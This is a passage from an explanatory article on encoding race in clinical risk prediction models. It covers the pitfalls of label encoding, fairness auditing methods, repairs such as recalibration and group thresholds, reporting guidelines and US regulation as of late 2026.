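That is an improvement only if staff admitted patients according to need. In that case, adding race corrected estimates that were too high for Black and Hispanic patients. Otherwise, it reproduced the staff's mistakes. The data can't settle this because they record only who was admitted, not who needed to be.

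### When some groups lose accuracy

Adding race can also make predictions worse for a group even when the outcome is right. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose two conditions for using attributes such as race, sex or age. For every group *g* and every other group *h*:

error for *g* when reported as *g* ≤ error for *g* in a model without the attributes

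error for *g* when reported as *g* ≤ error for *g* when reported as *h*

No group should get better predictions by withholding its attributes or giving false ones. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because it minimises the total error.

Their simplest example has 101 people. All the young men and old women have the outcome, and none of the young women or old men do. The best model without sex or age predicts that nobody has the outcome and makes 50 errors. A linear model with columns for sex and age makes only 24 errors, but it misclassifies all 24 young women, whom the first model classified correctly. Being young and being female each raise the score, so the model predicts the outcome for anyone who is both. A separate column for each combination of sex and age would prevent these errors.

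Suriyakumar and colleagues then tested logistic regression with one-hot encoding on six clinical datasets. In four of them, the error rate was significantly higher for at least one group defined by age, sex or HIV status. The paper's only test of race used 2,066 critically ill patients with acute kidney injury, divided into six groups by sex and race. Adding both attributes to the model reduced the overall error rate by 1.4 percentage points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men in the "other" group.

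The test set had only about 400 patients, and the paper's text and table give different ranges for the changes, so the exact sizes are unreliable. The concern is still reasonable, and checking it requires only one extra model. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend using race only when there is evidence of a gain, and using the model without race for groups that lose accuracy when it is included, though a hospital that did this would still use each patient's race to choose the model.

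### What other variables reveal

Removing the race column doesn't remove all information about race from a model's inputs. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs*, matched 844 Black intensive-care patients with 844 White ones by diagnosis, gender, age and severity of illness. They trained models to predict recorded race from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. The best model had an AUC of 0.74, and the same type of model had an AUC of 0.67 when distinguishing Hispanic from White patients.

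Much of the information came from the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, so skin colour affects its readings. Using these readings with heart and breathing rates gave an AUC of 0.72. When the researchers replaced the oximeter readings with oxygen measurements from arterial blood, the AUC fell to 0.60. A model restricted to invasive measurements still reached 0.64, and the researchers could not explain why.

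Deleting every input that reveals race would remove vital signs, and an intensive-care model would be of little use without them. Velichkovska and colleagues instead suggest using recorded race to check models for bias.

Their experiment shows that the information is available, but not that a model predicting death or admission would use it. The emergency department study suggests that such clues only partly substitute for race. Its network without race received vital signs, age and the patient's main complaint, yet adding race still changed the predictions. A model without race can therefore pick up some racial differences and still misjudge the risk of particular groups.

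### Why the encoding can decide the comparison

Comparing models with and without race is misleading if race is coded as an arbitrary integer. To illustrate this with the birth data, the table compares a model without race to two of the earlier logistic models and shows which mothers would get extra monitoring at a 30% threshold.

| Model | White | Black | Other | AUC | Groups monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
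| Without race | 31% | 31% | 31% | 0.50 | All |
| Race as Black 0, Caucasian 1, Other 2 | 31% | 30% | 32% | 0.52 | White, Other |
| Race with dummy encoding | 24% | 42% | 37% | 0.59 | Black, Other |

With integer codes, race looks useless because adding it hardly changes the predictions or the AUC. It also looks harmful because Black mothers' estimate falls just below 30%, so they lose monitoring even though they have the highest rate of low birth weight. A developer could reasonably remove race on this evidence. But dummy encoding, with the same data and the same type of model, reverses the result for Black mothers.

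This problem doesn't affect the emergency department study or the tests by Suriyakumar and colleagues, which used one-hot encoding, or the study by Zink and colleagues, which used a single yes-or-no column. But if a paper reports that race added nothing to a logistic regression without saying how it encoded race, the finding is weak evidence for leaving race out.

Deleting the race terms from a fitted model gives different predictions from fitting a new model without them. If White mothers are the reference group, deleting the terms from the dummy-encoded model gives every mother the White estimate of 24%, whereas a new model gives 31%. In the model with the original codes (White 1, Black 2, Other 3), deleting the term has the same effect as setting every mother's code to 0, which no group has. Every mother then gets an estimate of about 20%, which is lower than the observed rate in any group.

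### What the guidelines recommend

In GUIDE, a panel of 14 experts approved 31 statements, each with at least 75% agreement. The panel based its advice about race on the decision that the model supports, and did not recommend removing race from all models.

In shared decisions, such as whether to have a prostate biopsy, patients can suffer from both overestimates and underestimates, so they mainly need accurate predictions. For these models, GUIDE allows race only if its effect meets three conditions:

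- It is independent of other information that developers could obtain.
- It is statistically robust.
- It is large enough to change the decision for some patients.

The panel adds that even a substantial gain in accuracy may bring little clinical benefit, so a model without race may often be preferable. One reason the benefit may be small is that patients close to a well-chosen threshold have little to gain or lose from either decision.

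When a hospital rations care, patients want the estimate that gives them priority, whether or not it is accurate. GUIDE says that the decision to include race in these cases should depend mainly on whether doing so reduces disparities. Ladin and colleagues give the example of a lifestyle programme for the quarter of prediabetic patients at highest risk of diabetes. Black patients would make up 31% of those selected by a model without race and 51% of those selected by a model with it. The model without race would put some White patients ahead of Black patients who are at higher risk.

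Coots and colleagues argue that developers should judge a model by its effects on patients, not by its inputs or by whether it selects the same share of each group. In their lung cancer example, 74% of Black people and 62% of White people exceed the 2% risk threshold for screening. Selecting 62% of both groups would mean raising the threshold for Black people to about 2.6%, which would exclude some who would probably benefit. Judging a model by its effects still requires someone to decide how to weigh the benefits and harms, and patients may disagree.

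*Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* advises including race only when it can make the model fairer and developers clearly understand what it represents in their data. The second criterion is stricter than GUIDE's, which does not require developers to know why race predicts the outcome. Zink and colleagues could point to a specific reason, unreliable family histories. The Kaiser Permanente researchers attributed the differences in recurrence to structural racism but did not identify which conditions caused them, so their model might satisfy GUIDE without meeting this criterion.

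The stricter rule protects against models that repeat biased decisions, but it could leave a group with estimates known to be too low while researchers look for the cause. GUIDE's conditions are more practical for shared decisions, provided developers first check the outcome label for bias. Under either set of recommendations, developers need to compare the model's performance across racial groups, even when the model doesn't use race.

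## Auditing a model for differences between racial groups

A fairness audit checks a model's predictions and errors separately for each racial group. If the model uses race, the audit first has to establish how the race column is coded and used, because a coding error can change who gets care even when its effect is too small to detect in a small group's results.

### How race is stored and entered

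The auditor lists every value in the original race column and counts the patients with each one. This exposes codes such as 99 for "unknown", overlapping categories and groups too small to assess. The auditor then checks the data that reach the model after preparation. In a regression with five racial groups, four or five race coefficients mean that race was encoded as separate columns, while a single coefficient means label or target encoding. For a model built with a tree library, the auditor checks whether the developer declared the race column as categorical.

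If the company selling a model does not reveal how it works, an auditor can still submit the same patient several times, changing only the race. If the predicted risks for the five groups are 10%, 13%, 17%, 21% and 27%, each risk is about 0.3 above the previous one on the log-odds scale. A logistic model with a single numeric code for race produces equal steps like these, while a model with separate columns for the groups would produce them only by coincidence.

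### The renumbering test

Race codes are arbitrary, so a model's predictions should not depend on them. An auditor who can refit the model can test this directly:

1. Assign the codes to the racial groups in a different order.
2. Rerun every step that uses the codes, including filling in missing values and creating artificial patients, with the same training data, settings and random seed.
3. Compare each patient's old and new predictions. Report the average size of the change in each group and the number of patients who cross the decision threshold.
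4. Refit the original version with several other random seeds, to see how much predictions move through training noise alone.

In the data on 189 births, switching from the original codes to alphabetical ones changes the predicted risk by an average of 4 percentage points. The change is 14 points for Black mothers, 5 for mothers in the "other" group and less than 1 for White mothers.

Renumbering the racial groups once may not reveal that a model's predictions depend on the order of the codes, because reversing the order leaves an unpenalised logistic model's predictions unchanged. With five groups, a random order has a one in 60 chance of leaving them unchanged, so testing several random orders is very unlikely to miss the dependence.

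With one-hot encoding, renumbering the racial categories only reorders the columns, so predictions should change no more than they do between random seeds. If they change more, the likely cause is a dropped column combined with a penalty on the coefficients. Many tools drop the first category, so renumbering can change the reference group. In the earlier ridge regressions, changing the reference group shifted the estimate for Black mothers by up to four points.

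A large boosted model that uses label encoding may pass the audit because its trees can separate every group. This does not guarantee that a version with shallower trees or less training data will pass, so the auditor needs to repeat the test whenever the developer retrains the model.

### Comparing label, one-hot and no-race versions

The renumbering test shows whether the codes matter, but not whether they explain a gap between groups. To find out, the auditor fits three versions of the model to the same training patients: one with label encoding, one with one-hot encoding and one without race. The auditor tunes each version separately, since the best penalty or tree depth may differ.

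| Result on the test patients | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The gap shrinks when one-hot columns replace the label code | An encoding error |
| All three versions have the same gap | Something other than the encoding, such as the outcome label or another input |
| The one-hot and no-race versions give similar predictions | Race adds little to the other inputs |
| The one-hot version is worse for one small group | Too few patients to estimate that group's risk |

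The audit needs test patients who were not in the training data, because an unpenalised logistic regression with dummy encoding will always pass a check of each group's average risk on the data used to train it.

### Results for each group

For every group, the auditor reports the number of patients and outcomes, the average predicted risk beside the observed rate, the true-positive rate, the false-positive rate and the selection rate. A calibration plot is useful where a group is large enough. Each rate needs a confidence interval, which published audits often leave out. Rountree and Lin report in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) that fairness measures are commonly given as a single number.

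The births show why the interval matters. If *x* of *n* patients have the outcome and *p* = *x*/*n*, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of

(*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For the 11 low-weight births among 26 Black mothers, the interval is (0.497 ± 0.204)/1.148, or 26% to 61%, as given earlier. The table shows intervals calculated the same way for all three groups, beside the predictions of two label-encoded models.

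| Group | Births | Predicted, original codes | Predicted, alphabetical codes | Observed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 96 | 25% | 25% | 24% (17% to 33%) |
| Black | 26 | 32% | 46% | 42% (26% to 61%) |
| Other | 67 | 39% | 35% | 37% (27% to 49%) |

Every prediction falls inside its interval, so these births cannot show that either model is wrong. If the observed rate stayed at 42%, it would take about 80 Black mothers for the interval to exclude the original model's prediction of 32%. An auditor would need about 165 to have an 80% chance of detecting an error of that size.

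The renumbering test is much more sensitive here because it compares two predictions for the same mother instead of comparing a prediction with a few outcomes. But it can't show which prediction is more accurate.

True-positive rates are even less certain, because they are calculated only from patients who had the outcome. If a model flagged 8 of the 11 Black mothers who had a low-weight baby, the rate would be 73%, with a 95% interval from 43% to 90%. Failing to find a significant gap in a group this small is not evidence that the model treats the group fairly. It is also easy to mistake chance variation for a real gap, because four measures in five groups give 20 intervals, and about one of them would miss the true value even if nothing were wrong.

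### The grouping column

An audit needs each patient's recorded race even when the model doesn't use it. The grouping column should be separate from the model's inputs and keep the original category names. If the audit file stores race only as integers and someone fits a new encoder to it, the results for Black patients can be reported under another group's name.

Some fairness tools reduce race to a few values before they measure anything. Lale, a Python library for machine learning, has an encoder that gives patients a 1 if they belong to the "privileged" group, a 0 if they belong to the "unprivileged" group and 0.5 if they belong to neither. Unless the user specifies the unprivileged group, everyone outside the privileged group gets 0. If White mothers are the privileged group, the encoder then merges Black mothers with the "other" group. The original-codes model predicts a 37% risk for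 the merged group, against an observed 39%, and this two-point gap hides most of the ten-point error for Black mothers.

Specifying Black patients as the unprivileged group avoids this, but Asian and Hispanic patients and patients of unknown race then share the value 0.5. The encoder's output is meant for other fairness tools. A developer who used it as an ordinary input to a prediction model would be label-encoding race again, with a new false order.

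Researchers can also merge racial groups during the analysis. Heumos, Ehmele and colleagues (2024), in *An open-source framework for end-to-end analysis of electronic health record data*, present ehrapy, a Python package for exploring hospital records. They demonstrate it on more than 100,000 hospital visits by US patients with diabetes, using logistic regression to predict which patients would return within 30 days. Before fitting the model, they merged the three smallest racial groups, "Asian", "Hispanic" and "Other". The model missed 48% of the readmissions in the merged group. Readers can't tell from that figure whether the model missed readmissions equally often among Asian and Hispanic patients.

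Merging groups is sometimes unavoidable, because three readmissions are too few to give a useful estimate for a group. But the auditor can publish the counts for each original group and merge only in the rows that need it. The same package offers one-hot and label encoding, and Heumos and colleagues describe label encoding as representing categories "as ordinal values". A user who chooses label encoding for race has to know that the implied order is a drawback.

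### The threshold in use, and the period after deployment

Selection rates and error rates depend on the decision threshold, so the auditor should use the hospital's own. Software often defaults to 50%, a threshold at which none of the birth-weight models flags anyone. The auditor should also try thresholds slightly above and below the hospital's, because a group's results can change abruptly when many of its patients have similar estimates near the threshold. If a hospital selects the 5% of patients with the highest risk instead of using a fixed threshold, the cut-off moves whenever the mix of patients changes.

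An audit before launch can't settle whether a model is fair. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) write in *PROBAST+AI*, a tool for judging the quality of prediction models, that the ultimate assessment of fairness comes when a model is in daily use. By then the hospital may have changed its race categories, or its software may have refitted the encoder. As a simple safeguard, staff can invent a set of patients who are identical except for race, store the model's predictions for them at launch, and resubmit the same patients every month. Any change in the predictions means that the model or its data preparation has changed.

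Outcomes are harder to interpret after launch because the model affects who gets extra care. Suppose 100 flagged patients would each have a 40% risk without extra care, and the care prevents a quarter of the bad outcomes. Only 30 patients then have the outcome, so a model that correctly predicted 40% seems to overestimate risk. If the care works better in one racial group, the audit will show a gap in calibration that does not come from errors in the model's predictions.

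Staff may also respond differently to the same prediction. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which judges read about defendants with or without an estimate of their risk of reoffending. When judges saw the estimate, the probability of a prison sentence fell from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants and rose from 45.8% to 61.2% for relatively poor ones. A hospital should therefore record what care patients received as well as whom the model flagged.

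### What an audit cannot find

Calibration and error rates compare predictions with the recorded outcome, so they can't detect bias in the outcome itself. In the best-known case, commercial tools chose patients for extra care by predicting their future health costs. As Wang and colleagues explain, Black patients typically had lower costs because they were less likely to seek or receive care, so the tools gave them the same risk scores as White patients who were less sick. This reduced the number of Black patients selected for extra care by more than half.

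An audit that compared those predictions with actual costs could have found nothing wrong. The bias appeared when researchers compared patients' scores with their burden of illness. An auditor who suspects that the outcome label is biased needs a second measure of health, such as laboratory results, that doesn't depend on the same decisions as the label. Many hospitals will not have one for every patient. Wang and colleagues raise a similar concern about four widely used models of hospital readmission, because readmission reflects insurance and access to care as well as medical need.

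### Repairing a model that fails

An audit also repairs nothing, and each of the usual repairs has drawbacks.

If label encoding causes the difference between groups, the direct solution is to refit the model with one-hot or dummy columns. Refitting requires the training data, which a hospital that bought the model rarely has. The refitted model also needs its own audit because it will flag different patients.

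Developers can also refit the model after reweighing the training patients, which gives more weight to combinations of group and outcome that are rarer than they would be if group and outcome were unrelated. The clearest example in *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (Huang, Galal and colleagues, 2022), a review of earlier studies, is a model of postpartum depression. Reweighing did better than removing race. It raised the ratio of the two groups' selection rates from 0.31 to 0.79 and narrowed the gap in true-positive rates from 19 percentage points to 2.

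Reweighing can conflict with calibration, however. In the birth data, it would give every racial group the same weighted outcome rate, 31%. A model that used race alone would then predict 31% for all mothers, despite Black mothers' higher observed rate. Removing the recorded difference makes sense only if it is an artefact of biased data.

Recalibration by group leaves the original model in place and adjusts its output:

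new log-odds = *α*ᵣ + *β*ᵣ × old log-odds

Recalibration gives each group *r* its own *α* and *β*, estimated from local patients. In the simplest version, *β* is 1 and only *α* varies. With the original codes, Black mothers' predicted log-odds are 0.45 too low, so adding 0.45 raises their estimate from 32% to 42%. But with 26 mothers, the 95% interval for that correction runs from about −0.3 to 1.2, so the adjustment could easily make the estimates worse. Recalibration also adds race to a model that excluded it, and when only *α* varies, it can't change the ranking of patients within a group.

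Group-specific thresholds change a model's decisions without changing its estimates. Heumos and colleagues set such thresholds with ThresholdOptimizer, a tool from the fairness library Fairlearn. The share of readmissions that the model missed fell from 48% to 42% in the merged "Other" group and from 61% to 45% among patients of unknown race. The second improvement requires a separate threshold for patients who are grouped together only because their race is missing from the record.

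The main objection to using different thresholds for different racial groups is that two patients with the same estimated risk can get different care. This is hard to defend if the estimates are correct, but if they are wrong by a known amount, a different threshold only corrects for the error. With the original birth-weight codes, monitoring Black mothers at an estimated risk of about 26% or more gives the same decisions as adding 0.45 to their log-odds and keeping the threshold at 35%. Recalibrating the estimates in this way is still preferable because the doctor and patient then see a correct number.

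For an encoding error, refitting is better than either adjustment because it removes the cause, while the adjustments need a separate correction for each group that the numbering affected.

### How often researchers audit published models

Rountree and Lin examined 45 influential recent papers, 23 on predicting cardiovascular disease and 22 on predicting COVID-19. None evaluated a fairness measure or fitted separate models by race or ethnicity. Many could not have supported a useful audit. In 92% of the cardiovascular papers with data on race or ethnicity, one group made up more than half of the study population. The review covers only two diseases, and practice may have improved since the search in November 2023.

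Huang and colleagues searched for studies that had tested clinical machine learning models for racial bias and found 12 among 635 records. Eight concluded that bias was present and two that it was not, while the other two tested remedies without a baseline model for comparison. This sample is not a sound basis for estimating how many clinical models are biased, because researchers may be more likely to test a model they already suspect, or to publish when they find bias.

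The 12 studies are also hard to compare. Nine used only one fairness measure each, and the measure varied among true-positive rates, accuracy, calibration and others. All eight studies that tried a remedy reported success by their chosen measure, but this is little evidence of improvement on the measures they left out. Only one of the 12 examined a model in routine clinical use.

Even widely used models may not have been audited for differences between racial groups. Wang and colleagues examined four readmission models and found that none of the models' external validation studies had compared performance for Black and White patients.

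### What the reporting and appraisal guidelines require

Two guidelines shape how researchers describe and judge prediction models. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024) is a 27-item checklist for reporting a study. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in the *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist*, explain what each item covers, and several bear on race:

- Authors should define every predictor and list all categories of categorical ones.
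- They should describe any transformation of the predictors, and explain why they merged categories.
- They should state whether data preparation was similar across sociodemographic groups.
- They should describe any steps taken to make the model fair, and any recalibration for particular groups.
- They should report performance for key groups, with confidence intervals.

None of these checklist items mentions label or one-hot encoding by name. A paper could list five racial categories, as the checklist requires, and leave readers unsure whether the model received them as one column or five. Another item partly addresses this by requiring authors to report the full model. A published regression equation shows how many race coefficients there are. For a boosted model or neural network, readers would need the code, which authors may decline to share as long as they state this.

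PROBAST+AI is a tool with 34 questions for judging a study's quality. One is whether the developers handled continuous and categorical predictors appropriately, so an assessor could answer "no" for a logistic regression with label-encoded race. A single "no" does not automatically mean a poor rating, because the assessor makes an overall judgement. The question appears only in the part about developing a model, so someone who uses only the other part, to assess a later test of the same model, would not see it. Moons and colleagues included fairness in the guidance for all four areas of the tool rather than giving it a question of its own.

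The earlier version of PROBAST had the same question about predictors. *Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning*, a review of cancer research, judged that only 30 of 152 models (19.7%) handled predictors appropriately. The figure combines numeric and categorical predictors, so it doesn't show how many models mishandled a nominal variable such as race.

### US law in December 2026

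Following these guidelines is voluntary unless a journal or funder requires it, but US hospitals also have legal duties. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, among other characteristics, in health programmes that receive federal money (Department of Health and Human Services [HHS], 2026). A 2024 rule applied this to prediction models. Under 45 CFR 92.210, hospitals and other covered organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools whose inputs measure race and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using each one.

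The regulation doesn't ban race as an input or require a particular encoding or an audit. The duty to identify tools covers only those that use race or another protected characteristic as an input. A model that uses no such input can still violate the general ban on discrimination, but a hospital doesn't have the same duty to identify it.

A court has struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concern gender identity, but 92.210 is not among the affected provisions listed in the Federal Register (2026) notice of 2 June. A 2026 final rule on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act may matter more. It ended the department's use of disparate impact, the principle that a neutral practice can be discriminatory if it harms one racial group more than others (KFF, *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so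 the change will probably make it harder for federal officials to act against an unintended coding error, though it is unclear how they will enforce 92.210.

As of January 2026, separate rules required companies that make certified health record software to supply a "model card" for each predictive tool included in that software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026). The card describes the tool's intended use, target patients, known risks, training data, inputs and external validation. An auditor could learn from it whether race is an input, but not necessarily how the developer encoded it.

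This source of information may not last, because in December 2025 HHS proposed removing the model card requirement as part of a set of deregulatory changes. The responsible office said it had "no publicly available evidence" that the requirement had improved patient care, according to Healthcare Dive. But the requirement had been in force for only about a year, a short time for such evidence to appear. Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* gave August 2026 as the expected date of the final rule, but in early December it was still unclear whether the department had issued it. Whatever the outcome, a hospital that buys a model can use the purchase contract to require the vendor to disclose how the model encodes race and its results for each group.
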